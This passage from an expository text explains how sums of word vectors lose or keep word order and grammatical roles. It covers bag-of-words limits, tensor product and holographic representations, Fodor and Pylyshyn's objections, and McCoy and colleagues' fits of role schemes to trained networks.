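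An average works in the same way but returns proportions instead of counts. It can't distinguish a sentence from the same sentence written twice.

Arora and colleagues tried a closely related procedure on film reviews. Trained word vectors needed about half as many dimensions as random ones for near-perfect recovery. This surprised them because the usual guarantees require nearly perpendicular vectors, whereas training gives related words similar vectors. They suggest that words that occur together end up close together, which makes it easier to separate them from the rest with a flat surface. Consistent with this, trained vectors did worse than random ones when the "documents" were words picked at random.

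They also proved that, with random word vectors of high enough dimension, a linear classifier trained on the sum does nearly as well as the best linear classifier on the full list of word counts. The required dimension grows with the length of the longest document, but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. So a sum of word vectors can be a good record of a document's words, in a form that a linear classifier can use.

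### Adding vectors for word pairs

The same paper extends the code by multiplying the vectors of each adjacent pair of words entry by entry, summing the products over the document, and placing this second sum after the first. "Not bad, good" and "not good, bad" have the same words, but *not* is next to *bad* in one and next to *good* in the other, so their second sums generally differ.

This recovers which words are neighbours, but not which comes first, since an entry-by-entry product is the same in either order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both have the pairs *cats*–*chase* and *chase*–*dogs*. Arora and colleagues mention a version that keeps the order by representing each pair as the outer product of its two vectors, a table of every entry of the first multiplied by every entry of the second. They did not use it because of its size. With their 1,600-dimensional vectors, each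 table would have 2.56 million entries.

Even ordered pairs of neighbouring words record only local order. "Cats chase dogs so cats fear dogs" and "cats fear dogs so cats chase dogs" reverse cause and effect, but they contain the same six pairs.

| Does the sum differ between… | Words only | Words and unordered pairs | Words and ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad, good" and "not good, bad" | No | Yes | Yes |
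| "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" | No | No | Yes |
| "cats chase dogs so cats fear dogs" and "cats fear dogs so cats chase dogs" | No | No | No |

Word order mattered little on the classification tasks of the time. Adding unordered word pairs raised accuracy from 85.2% to 89.6% on sorting questions by type, but only from 89.2% to 89.4% on judging whether a long film review was positive. When Arora and colleagues used the counts themselves instead of vectors, merging the two orders of each pair made no significant difference. High scores on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that a code represents who did what to whom.

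### Predicting word order from an average

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) ran a more direct test in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. They trained a small neural network to predict which of two words came first in a Wikipedia sentence, given the two words' separate vectors and the average of the sentence's word vectors. The network was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

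To find out why, Adi and colleagues trained the network on the two word vectors without the sentence vector. Accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points. Most of the success came from the fact that some English words tend to come before others.

The remaining 3 points can come from the bag, because the *other* words in the sentence can change the likely order. Given only *man* and *dog*, it is hard to know which came first. If the sentence also contains *bit*, *dog* probably came first, and if it contains *walked*, *man* probably came first.

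Adi and colleagues then shuffled the words of every sentence at random and repeated the test. Shuffling leaves the average unchanged but destroys any connection between the words and their order, and accuracy dropped to chance. They also trained a recurrent network to reproduce each sentence from a single vector. Those vectors allowed 91% accuracy on ordinary sentences and only slightly less on shuffled ones, so they must have contained the order itself.

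The average also contained some information about sentence length, even though it divides by the number of words. A classifier chose the correct one of eight length ranges 45% to 65% of the time, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common range. Positive and negative entries cancel more thoroughly when more words are averaged, so longer sentences tend to have smaller average vectors.

### People who see the words without the order

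Word order helps show who did what, but in many sentences the words alone make that clear. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, measured how often this happens. They took clauses with a subject, a verb and an object from real texts and reduced each to three words, removing any endings that would reveal which noun was the subject. Participants saw the verb followed by the two nouns in random order, as in "chewed bone dog", and chose the noun doing the action.

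Four experiments with English speakers used 500 to 589 clauses each and had 329 participants after exclusions. Average accuracy ranged from 88.0% to 89.7%. In a fifth experiment, 79 Russian speakers averaged 86.7%. Errors were concentrated in a minority of clauses. In the English experiments, accuracy was above 90% for about 70% of the clauses, while most people chose the wrong noun for about 5% of them.

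People did best when the subject was animate and the object was not ("guys cooked food"), and worst when only the object was animate ("shops have owners"). Clauses with two animate nouns, such as "Petrarch meets Laura", were also hard, because either person could plausibly be the subject.

Mahowald and colleagues ran a similar test in 30 languages, using neural networks. Each network received the word vectors of the verb and the two nouns, with the nouns in random order, and predicted which noun was the subject. The median accuracy was 87%.

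These experiments left out clauses with pronouns, which made up 85% of the transitive clauses in the English sample. Many pronouns have different subject and object forms. "She chased him" and "he chased her" therefore contain different words, so their averages differ. Allowing for this, Mahowald and colleagues estimated that English word order is redundant in about 95% of simple transitive clauses.

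Russian nouns often do the same thing with their endings. *Sobaka* is a dog as subject and *sobaku* a dog as object, so a code with one vector per word form gives them different vectors. When the researchers left the endings on, 87% of a sample of 194 Russian clauses were unambiguous from word forms alone. The theorem still applies to such a code, but swapping two nouns' roles now changes the words themselves, so the bag changes too.

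The figure of about 89% may be too low for ordinary reading, because participants had no surrounding text to help them. It may also be too high, because they had to sort out only two nouns and a verb, and a long sentence with several clauses would be much harder to reconstruct from its words.

### How much information is missing

When *cats*, *chase* and *mice* had their usual arrangement 95% of the time, the bag left about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the roles. If the usual arrangement of a bag accounts for only 90% of its uses, and one other arrangement for the rest, the figure rises to

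−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

This is still less than half of the full bit that is missing when the two arrangements are equally common.

When the success rate is 90% over many *different* bags, the average loss can be less than 0.47 bits. If eight bags in ten allow only one arrangement and the other two each have two equally likely arrangements, the best guesser is still right 90% of the time, but the average loss is only 0.2 bits. If every bag has at most two possible arrangements, the average loss at this success rate must be between 0.2 and 0.47 bits. By the same reasoning, since the English speakers were 89% accurate, the average loss for clauses like those in the experiment is at most about half a bit.

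The loss varies widely around this average. In the 90% case, learning that a sentence has the usual arrangement provides only 0.15 bits, because a reader would have assumed it anyway, while learning that it has the unusual one provides 3.3 bits. Someone who guesses the arrangement from the bag of words will do well on most text but get "the man bit the dog" wrong every time. For this reason, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested language models on sentences in which either participant could equally well have performed the action.

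## Sums of role-tagged vectors

An average of word vectors loses the words' roles. One way to keep the roles is to change each word's vector according to its role before adding. The result is still a sum and a single vector, and a linear readout can recover who did what.

### A matrix for each role

Wattenberg and Viégas consider the code Ax + By for ordered pairs, with a matrix for each position. If A is the matrix for subjects and B the matrix for objects, a sentence with subject a and object b has the vector Aa + Bb. This differs from the vector for the sentence with the roles swapped by (A − B)(a − b), so almost any two different matrices give the two sentences different vectors. The weights of 0.4 and 0.6 that Mitchell and Lapata tried are a special case in which A and B are multiples of the identity matrix.

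Weights like these are hard to read, because a word's strength may also vary for other reasons. The roles are easier to tell apart if A and B map the same word to different directions. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest random orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles. If v is the feature vector for *cats*, then Av stands for cats as subject and Bv for cats as object. In a high-dimensional space, these two vectors are nearly perpendicular. The inner product of the sentence vector with Av then shows, with a small error, whether cats are the subject.

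The error is larger than it would be without roles because the same space now has to hold two vectors for every feature. A sparse autoencoder would probably learn these as two separate features. A list of ten items needs ten matrices, and ten vectors for each feature.

The roles do not interfere if A and B write to different dimensions. Let *cats* be (1, 0) and *dogs* be (0, 1), and let A put a word's vector in the first two of four dimensions and B put it in the last two. "Cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). The verb term is the same in both sentences and is left out here.

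### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave each role a vector instead of a matrix. The code multiplies each filler's vector by its role's vector, using the outer product, and adds up the results:

x = Σ f ⊗ r

The table f ⊗ r has a row for each entry of f and a column for each entry of r. The name *tensor product representation* comes from the tensor product, which also covers products of three or more vectors.

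Let *subject* be (1, 0) and *object* be (0, 1), with the same vectors for *cats* and *dogs* as before. Then *cats* ⊗ *subject* has a 1 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere, and *dogs* ⊗ *object* has a 1 in the bottom right. Their sum is the identity matrix. For "dogs chase cats", the ones are in the other two cells.

| | "Cats chase dogs": column 1 | column 2 | "Dogs chase cats": column 1 | column 2 |
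|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In general, swapping fillers a and b between roles r and s changes the sum by

a ⊗ r + b ⊗ s − b ⊗ r − a ⊗ s = (a − b) ⊗ (r − s).

An outer product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so the swap changes the sum unless the two fillers or the two roles have the same vector. In the example, a − b and r − s are both (1, −1). Their outer product has 1 on the diagonal and −1 off it, which is the first matrix in the table minus the second.

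Reading the first matrix column by column gives the vector (1, 0, 0, 1), and the second gives (0, 1, 1, 0), the same vectors as in the matrix code that used separate dimensions. This happens whenever each role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, because the outer product then copies the filler into a block of units reserved for that role. Smolensky points out that many earlier networks had used this special case without describing it in these terms. For example, NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, had a separate pool of input units for each of seven letter positions.

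The two types of code are closely related even when the role vectors are less simple. For a fixed role, f ⊗ r is a linear function of f, so each role acts as a matrix. Conversely, we can get Aa + Bb by placing a and b in separate blocks of one vector and multiplying it by the matrix [A B]. Matrix binding is therefore a tensor product representation followed by a fixed linear map. McCoy and colleagues use this broader form, W(Σ f ⊗ r) + c, where W is a matrix and c a constant vector, to test whether trained networks have such codes.

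### Reading out the subject

Smolensky calls the recovery of a filler from its role *unbinding*. To find the subject, we multiply the sentence's matrix by the subject's vector, (1, 0). For "cats chase dogs", each entry of the result is the inner product of a row with (1, 0):

- Row 1 gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.
- Row 2 gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.

The result is (1, 0), the vector for *cats*. The same steps on the other matrix give (0, 1), the vector for *dogs*. To find the object, we multiply by (0, 1) instead.

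This works because multiplying f ⊗ r by a vector u gives f times the inner product r·u. For the whole sum,

(Σ f ⊗ r) u = Σ (r·u) f.

If u has an inner product of 1 with the subject's role vector and 0 with all the others, only the subject's filler remains. Once u is fixed, every entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the entries of x, so this is a linear readout. (A network that decides while running which role to look up has to multiply one set of activations by another, and Smolensky's design includes units that do this.)

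Tagging the words with roles preserves the bag of words. Multiplying either matrix by (1, 1) gives (1, 1), which is *cats* plus *dogs*, the plain sum of the word vectors.

We can also use a filler to find its role. Multiplying the *cats* vector by the matrix for "cats chase dogs" gives (1, 0), the subject role. If the same filler occurs in two roles, as in "cats chase cats", the result is the sum of both role vectors.

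The exclusive-or example's limit on linear readouts still applies, however well the code represents the roles. Suppose we want a linear readout to detect whether the subject and object are the same. The matrices for "cats chase cats" and "dogs chase dogs" add up to a matrix of four ones, and so do those for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". The readout must therefore give both pairs the same total, although the right answer is yes for both sentences in the first pair and no for both in the second. Smolensky shows more generally that the vectors for the strings *ax*, *bx*, *ay* and *by* satisfy an equation of this type however we represent each letter in each position. A linear readout can identify the subject and the object, but comparing them takes a nonlinear step.

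### Role vectors that overlap

In the example, the two role vectors are perpendicular. Suppose instead that *object* is (0.6, 0.8), so its inner product with *subject* is 0.6. The matrix for "cats chase dogs" then has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by *subject* gives (1, 0.6), which is *cats* plus 0.6 times *dogs*.

Smolensky calls the unwanted part an intrusion. Its size relative to the correct filler is the cosine of the angle between the role vectors, multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. We can remove the intrusion by reading with a different vector. The vector (1, −0.75) has an inner product of 1 with *subject* and of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with *object*, so multiplying the matrix by it gives exactly (1, 0). As with feature vectors, the best direction for reading a role can differ from the one that represents it.

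Such a reading vector exists for every role if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Smolensky proved that unbinding is then exact. But R linearly independent role vectors need at least R dimensions, so with d-dimensional fillers the whole code needs at least dR dimensions, the same number that R separate blocks would use. For 1,000-dimensional word vectors and 20 roles, that minimum is 20,000 dimensions.

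Without linear independence of the role vectors, no reading vector is exact for every choice of fillers. Swapping two different fillers still changes the code, since the difference (a − b) ⊗ (r − s) is not zero as long as the role vectors differ. In larger rearrangements, the changes may cancel. For example, the code that multiplied each digit by its position, a tensor product representation with one-dimensional fillers and roles, gave 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3 the same total.

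With nearly perpendicular role vectors, a code can have many more roles than dimensions for them, as long as each sentence uses only a few. This is superposition applied to roles. Smolensky calculated that, for random role vectors of length 1 in N dimensions, the average size of an intrusion from one role into another is about √(2/(π(N − 1))). With N = 100, this is 8% of the size of the correct filler, and at about 13 filler–role pairs the intrusions add up to the size of the filler itself. This estimate is pessimistic because it adds the absolute sizes of errors that partly cancel.

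A code with 100 separate blocks would hold 100 fillers without error but have no room for another. The random code becomes unreliable with fewer fillers, but gradually, and any number of different roles can share it.

### Keeping the vector short

If a code binds a 512-dimensional filler to a 512-dimensional role by taking their outer product, the resulting pair has 262,144 entries. Using that pair as a filler in a larger structure requires another increase in size.

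Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, avoided this by compressing the outer product with an operation called circular convolution. It adds up the cells of the table along diagonals that wrap around at the edges, and the result is as long as the original vectors. For vectors with two entries,

(a₀, a₁) ⊛ (b₀, b₁) = (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, a₀b₁ + a₁b₀).

The compression reduces the four cells of the earlier example to two numbers. "Cats chase dogs" becomes (2, 0) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (0, 2), so the role swap is still visible. But the compression loses the difference between "cats chase cats" and "dogs chase dogs", which both become (1, 1). In the full matrices, the 1s are in the top row for the first sentence and in the bottom row for the second.

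Plate's scheme uses long random vectors, typically with hundreds or thousands of entries, which makes exact collisions like this unlikely. To unbind a role, the scheme reverses the order of all but the first entry in the role's vector, then convolves the result with the sum. This gives the filler plus noise. In Plate's analysis, the noise in each entry is about as large as the entry itself, even when only one pair is stored.

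The noisy vector is good enough to recognise which known filler was stored, because it is still much closer to the right filler than to unrelated ones. Plate therefore adds a clean-up memory, which contains all the possible fillers and returns the closest match. In one example with 1,024 items, each with a random vector of 512 entries, a single vector can comfortably hold three pairs of items. Identifying three pairs takes slightly less than 60 bits, which is a small amount to store in 512 numbers. The clean-up step is nonlinear, so these codes depend on linear readouts only to produce the noisy vector.

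Codes that combine vectors in pairs and add the results are called *vector symbolic architectures*. In *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022) compared codes in which each entry of a pair's vector is a weighted sum of products of one filler entry and one role entry. Outer products and circular convolution both have this form. The role-swap formula also holds for such codes, so swapping the roles changes the sum by the vector the code assigns to the pair (a − b, r − s).

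With one pair and no increase in vector length, circular convolution left an average squared error of half the filler's variance. Numerical optimisation reduced this to a fifth, and the solution followed the multiplication rules of the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. The advantage disappears with many pairs, for which randomly chosen weights do as well.

Hiratani and Sompolinsky also mention a code that makes no error with one pair. It represents filler a and role r as a + r, and recovers a by subtracting r. With two pairs, the sum is a + r + b + s, and subtracting r leaves a + b + s. Swapping a and b doesn't change the sum, because the code has no interaction between filler and role. This code would rank first in a test with a single pair, even though it can't represent who did what to whom.

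### Binding two entities to each other

Circular convolution is commutative, so *cats* ⊛ *subject* equals *subject* ⊛ *cats*. This is harmless when fillers and roles are different kinds of things, because nobody needs to distinguish "cats in the role of subject" from "subject in the role of cats".

But if we drop the roles and bind the two animals directly, "cats chase dogs" becomes *cats* ⊛ *dogs* and "dogs chase cats" becomes *dogs* ⊛ *cats*, which is the same vector because ⊛ is commutative. The entry-by-entry product of two word vectors lost the order for the same reason. The outer product preserves the order, since *cats* ⊗ *dogs* has its 1 in the top right cell and *dogs* ⊗ *cats* has it in the bottom left.

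A commutative operation can still represent an ordered pair if we first do something to one of the two vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a method for vectors of ones and zeros that shuffles the entries of the second vector in a fixed way, P, and then combines the two with exclusive-or:

r = x ⊕ P(y)

Anyone who knows y can recover x by taking the exclusive-or of r and P(y), because applying the same exclusive-or twice cancels it. The shuffle marks y as the second item, as a role would. It also makes it possible to bind a vector to itself, which would otherwise give all zeros.

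Commutativity causes trouble again when structures are nested. Plate represents "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" by binding Mark to two roles in succession, the agent of eating and the object of causing. If every verb shared the same agent and object vectors, the agent of an object would have the same tag as the object of an agent, since *object* ⊛ *agent* equals *agent* ⊛ *object*. Plate reduces the problem by giving each verb its own role vectors, but it remains when a verb is nested within itself. Suppose that event A causing event B caused event C to cause event D. B is the object of the agent and C is the agent of the object, and all these roles belong to *cause*, so swapping B and C leaves the vector unchanged. Non-commutative variants of circular convolution avoid this, as do outer products.

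### Fodor and Pylyshyn on role markers

The idea of tagging words with roles is older than these codes, and so is a well-known criticism of it. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that human thought requires symbols with parts, like the sentences of a language, and that the neural network models of the time had nothing of the kind. They considered a proposal, which they attributed to Hinton and colleagues among others, to represent the belief that John loves Mary by a set of active features:

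{+John-subject; +loves; +Mary-object}

The set {+John-subject; +loves; +Mary-object} differs from {+Mary-subject; +loves; +John-object}, and the sums of their three feature vectors would normally differ too. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objections are about what the features have in common and what happens in longer sentences, not about loss of order.

Fodor and Pylyshyn take "John-subject" to be a primitive feature, whose name has parts although the feature does not. It is then no more closely related to "John-object" than to "has-a-handle". But people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, a regularity that Fodor and Pylyshyn call systematicity. If the two thoughts use unrelated features, there is no reason why someone who has one set should have the other. They add that {+John-subject; +Mary-object} is a subset of the features for "John loves Mary", just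 as {+loves; +Mary-object} is, yet only "loves Mary" is a real part of the sentence.

A tensor product representation answers the point about unrelated features, because *John* ⊗ *subject* and *John* ⊗ *object* share the factor *John*, and *John* ⊗ *subject* and *Mary* ⊗ *subject* share the factor *subject*. A system that has vectors for 10,000 words and three roles can form all 30,000 combinations without learning a separate vector for each. Its method for reading out the subject also works for a word that has never been a subject before. Smolensky's work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990) objected that connectionists had already made many attempts to build structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

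Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a system of structured symbols, but they thought the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would explain only how the hardware worked. Smolensky disagreed, arguing that processing should consist of many soft constraints acting in parallel on the whole vector rather than rules applied one at a time. This dispute over what explains thought does not affect whether the vector contains the roles.

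### Two clauses at once

Fodor and Pylyshyn's other objection concerns any code with a fixed set of grammatical roles, including tensor product representations. They ask how the features would represent the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. John and Bill are both agents, and Mary and Sally are both patients (the ones acted on). The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary has the same features, because nothing connects Mary to the loving rather than the hating.

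In a tensor product representation, "cats chase dogs and birds fear fish" becomes

(cats + birds) ⊗ subject + (chase + fear) ⊗ verb + (dogs + fish) ⊗ object

if we leave out *and*. Unbinding the subject gives *cats* + *birds*, unbinding the object gives *dogs* + *fish*, and the sum does not show which goes with which. Four descriptions have this vector:

- cats chase dogs and birds fear fish
- cats chase fish and birds fear dogs
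- cats fear dogs and birds chase fish
- cats fear fish and birds chase dogs

If all four possibilities are equally likely, 2 bits are missing. With three clauses of three different words each, there are 36 possibilities, and about 5.2 bits are missing.

When *dogs* and *fish* are both tagged as objects, exchanging them changes the sum by (dogs − fish) ⊗ (object − object), which is zero. Using more dimensions or better vectors would not change this. The same is true for any function g of word and role, with or without an interaction, because the two words contribute g(dogs, object) + g(fish, object) in either order. The theorem about role swaps shows that a code needs an interaction to distinguish two roles, but the code must also give the two roles different tags.

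Smolensky noticed the same problem with strings of letters. If each letter's role is its position, the sum of the codes for *ab* and *cd* equals the sum for *ad* and *cb*. One solution is to define a letter's role by its right-hand neighbour, so that *a* has the role "before *b*" and *c* has the role "before *d*". Plate's verb-specific roles have a similar effect on sentences. If *dogs* is the object of chasing and *fish* is the object of fearing, the four descriptions get different vectors. But the method fails when the verbs are the same. For example, "cats chase dogs and birds chase fish" has the same vector as "cats chase fish and birds chase dogs".

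Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered more specific features, such as "John as the agent of a hating of Mary". This would require what they call a "grotesque explosion of primitives". With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, there would be 100 million such features for agents alone. Even these would not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary", since the people do the same things in both.

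Giving each clause its own tag solves the problem with far fewer ingredients:

(cats ⊗ subject + chase ⊗ verb + dogs ⊗ object) ⊗ clause 1 + (birds ⊗ subject + fear ⊗ verb + fish ⊗ object) ⊗ clause 2

Each term is now the product of three vectors, a block of numbers with three indices instead of two. To find out what the cats chase, we first unbind clause 1, which leaves the matrix for "cats chase dogs", and then unbind the object as before. Both steps are linear. Exchanging *dogs* and *fish* now changes the sum by

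(dogs − fish) ⊗ object ⊗ (clause 1 − clause 2),

which is not zero. For the sentences with *because*, the clause tags can be *cause* and *effect*, and the two beliefs then have different vectors.

Plate does the same for objects in a scene: he convolves each object's features with a vector for that object and then adds the results. A red circle with a blue triangle therefore gets a different sum from a red triangle with a blue circle.

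### Roles inside roles

Clause tags work for a known number of clauses side by side, but one clause can also contain another. In "birds know that cats chase dogs", *cats* is the subject of a clause that is itself the object of *know*. A more general solution is to define a word's role as its whole path through the sentence's structure.

Smolensky shows how to do this for binary trees, in which every branching point has a left and a right branch. The sentence "cats chase dogs" can be represented as the tree [cats [chase dogs]]. *Cats* is at the end of the path *left*, *chase* is at the end of *right, left*, and *dogs* is at the end of *right, right*. If each path has its own role vector and these vectors are linearly independent, the sum determines the tree.

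We can also take the tree apart with linear operations. One matrix removes the first step from every path that starts with *right* and sends every path that starts with *left* to zero. Applying it to the vector for "cats chase dogs" gives the vector for "chase dogs", with *chase* now at *left* and *dogs* at *right*. The same matrix works on any tree, whatever words it contains. With this matrix and the matching one for left branches, we can extract a clause at any depth.

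Instead of giving each path an unrelated role vector, we can build them all from two vectors, one for *left* and one for *right*, by taking an outer product for every step. If the two vectors have two entries each, the number of dimensions doubles with each level. With 1,000-dimensional word vectors, representing the words five steps down takes 32,000 numbers, and representing those ten steps down takes more than a million. Plate reports that Smolensky suggested a fixed limit on depth to keep the size manageable.

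Two of the methods above keep the number of dimensions constant. With circular convolution, a whole clause's vector has as many dimensions as a word's, so it can be a filler in a larger clause. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest a similar method using two random matrices, where the vector for a branching point is M₁ times the vector of its left branch plus M₂ times the vector of its right branch. A word's path then corresponds to a product of matrices, and since M₁M₂ generally differs from M₂M₁, "left, then right" has a different effect from "right, then left".

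In both cases the interference grows as the structure gets larger. Plate limits it by reading a nested sentence one level at a time, cleaning up each clause before unbinding the roles inside it. This is slower than unbinding several roles at once, and the clean-up memory must already contain the whole clause.

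## Networks trained to pack a list into one vector

Smolensky and Plate chose their role vectors and binding operations by hand. A network that learns from examples might store a list in some other way, and might not use a sum. McCoy and colleagues studied this in small networks trained to rearrange lists of letters.

### Three tasks that depend on order

Each network has an encoder that turns the list into numbers and a decoder that produces the output from those numbers. Given Q M Z V R, a copying network should return the same list, and a reversing network should return R V Z M Q. An interleaving network should take letters from the two ends in turn and return Q R M V Z. The lists had one to six letters, with repeats allowed. The researchers trained the networks on 50,000 lists and tested them on 5,000 others.

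McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of each of four types of network on each task, 120 networks in all, and every copy learned its task almost perfectly. The multi-layer perceptrons, which process all the positions at once, and the recurrent networks had to pack the whole list into 64 numbers. A standard transformer keeps a vector for every letter, and its decoder has access to all of them, so no single vector has to hold more than one letter. The fourth type was therefore a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder receives only the vector at the first position.

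### Fitting a formula and testing it with the decoder

Their method, DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule that gives every letter in a list a role.
2. Fit the formula W(Σ f ⊗ r) + c to the encoder's vectors, by adjusting the letter vectors f, the role vectors r, the matrix W and the constant c until the squared error is as small as possible.
3. Use the formula to compute vectors for new lists, feed them to the network's own decoder, and count how often the whole output is correct.

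The letter and role vectors had 20 entries each, so each outer product had 400, which W reduced to 64. The decoder gets no further training, so it cannot adapt to the formula's vectors. This makes the third step a stricter test than the squared error, because a formula with a low error could still miss a small remainder that the decoder needs, like the one in CLIP that showed which properties belonged together.

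The table shows the five role schemes for the list Q M Z C.

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | first of four | second of four | third of four | fourth of four | 21 |
| Wickelroles | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and end | 729 |
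| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

Bidirectional roles give a letter's position from both ends, which amounts to its position and the length of the list. Wickelroles, which come from a 1969 theory by the psychologist Wickelgren, give the letter's two neighbours.

In the bag-of-words scheme every letter has the same role vector r, so the formula reduces to

Σ u(f) + c, where u(f) = W(f ⊗ r).

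This is a plain sum of letter vectors plus a constant, which is the code the permutation argument applies to. The fit finds the letter vectors that make the sum work best, so a failure can't be due to a poor choice of vectors in advance, although the fit is limited by having to place 26 letter vectors in 20 dimensions. Whatever vectors it finds, Q M Z and Z M Q get the same sum and therefore the same output, which is right for at most one of them. Six different letters have 720 possible orders, and the decoder can be right for only one.

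### Which schemes fit

Bidirectional roles worked for every type of network and every task. On average, the decoder produced the right list more than 99% of the time in 11 of the 12 combinations, and 97.3% of the time for the reversing bottleneck transformer. For the reversing recurrent networks, the worst of the ten copies reached 99.98%. The bag-of-words scheme did poorly on all three tasks.

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, using lists of up to six digits. They trained five recurrent networks on each of four tasks, the fourth of which was sorting. The table gives the average proportion of lists that came out entirely correct.

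| Role scheme | Copying | Reversing | Interleaving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Right-to-left | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Bidirectional | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Wickelroles | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Bag-of-words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

Left-to-right and right-to-left roles are each enough to reconstruct a list. For lists of a single length the two schemes are equivalent, because the first of six letters is always the sixth from last. They give such different results because they relate lists of different lengths in different ways. With left-to-right roles, the third item adds the same vector whether the list has three items or six. A reversing network has to produce the last item first, however long the list is, so counting from the end suits it better.

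Subtracting vectors gives another way to check this. In McCoy, Linzen and colleagues' *Uncovering compositional structure in neural networks*, a web page about the digit experiments, one example is

[4, 6, 2] − [4, 6] = [3, 9, 2] − [3, 9],

where each bracket stands for the vector of that list. With left-to-right roles, both sides equal the vector for "2 in third place". With right-to-left roles, adding the 2 changes the role of every earlier digit, so the terms don't cancel. In the copying network on that page, equations that hold under bidirectional roles always worked. Those that need left-to-right roles were less reliable, and those that need right-to-left roles were less reliable still.

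The success of bidirectional roles doesn't seem to come just from having more roles, which gives the fit more numbers to adjust. Wickelroles have far more roles but did worse in every combination. They can't distinguish A A B A A A from A A A B A A, which contain exactly the same letter–neighbour pairs, but few lists are like this. Left-to-right and right-to-left schemes have the same number of roles but often gave very different results.

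The formula is also quite restrictive. With bidirectional roles, changing the first letter of a five-letter list from Q to V must move the vector by the same amount whatever the other four letters are. A nonlinear network doesn't have to behave this way, and some don't. In the digit experiments, McCoy and colleagues also trained networks that read and wrote each list in both directions at once, and none of the schemes they tried fitted these networks well. However, these networks copied only 83% of lists correctly, so they may never have learned a reliable way to store order.

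### Networks that have no use for order

The bag-of-words scheme may have failed because the networks stored order, or because a formula with one role is too simple to fit any network. Sorting helps distinguish these explanations because the output depends only on which letters are present and how often. A network that turns Q M Z V R into M Q R V Z can discard the original order.

In the sorting networks, bag-of-words roles gave the right output for 89% of digit lists, but for essentially none in the other three tasks. McCoy and colleagues found the same contrast with letters, where the scheme fitted all four types of network at least reasonably well. The simple formula can therefore work when order doesn't matter.

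However, bidirectional roles still did somewhat better than bag-of-words roles for most types of sorting network. Any scheme can imitate bag-of-words roles by giving all its roles the same vector, so this advantage suggests that the vectors kept some information about order that the task didn't require. The best scheme for the standard transformer reached only 87.1%, and the best for the recurrent network 93.5%, so no scheme captured these networks completely.

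The earlier work found a similar pattern in four sentence encoders of the time, which turn a sentence into one vector. McCoy and colleagues trained classifiers on the original vectors, then tested them on the fitted vectors. For the InferSent encoder, the classifiers' answers stayed the same 77% of the time with a bag-of-words fit and 79% with the best ordered scheme, averaged over three tasks about sentiment, paraphrase and similarity. Order mattered more for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with figures of 71% and 77%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these encoders kept little structure because their training tasks seldom required it.

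### One fit, several possible codes

The good fits for copying, reversing and interleaving show that a sum can replace the encoder's vector if each term depends jointly on a letter and its position, but they don't identify which roles the network uses. If a network uses left-to-right roles, the third letter adds the same vector in a list of any length. Bidirectional roles will also fit this network perfectly, by giving "third of four" and "third of six" the same vector. McCoy and colleagues point out that finding the roles a network uses would require simplifying the successful formula until it stopped working, which they did not attempt.

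The fits don't show which binding method the networks use either. Because W can be any matrix, the formula includes circular convolution and the other vector symbolic architectures as special cases. It can even fit a code that assigns an unrelated vector to every letter–position pair. Only a test on pairs left out of the fit can detect such a code.

The fits also don't explain how the encoder computes its vectors. A recurrent network computes its final vector through a series of nonlinear updates, and it need not form an outer product at any stage. Finally, a formula can score 100% accuracy even if it omits information in the vector that the decoder doesn't use.

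### Storing position as size

One code that the formula covers uses a single number for each role, like the earlier code that doubled the subject's vector. Here the first item in a list counts double:

- The list a, b has the vector 2a + b.
- The list b, a has the vector a + 2b.

Each item keeps its direction, and only its size depends on its position in the list. If a is (1, 0) and b is (0, 1), the list a, b becomes (2, 1) and the list b, a becomes (1, 2). To decode (2, 1), we take the larger entry, which is a's, so a came first. Subtracting 2a leaves (0, 1), so b came second.

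Reading the second item without first removing the other is harder. The table gives all four lists of two items.

| List | Vector | Is the first item a? | Is the second item a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 3a | Yes | Yes |
| a, b | 2a + b | Yes | No |
| b, a | a + 2b | No | Yes |
| b, b | 3b | No | No |

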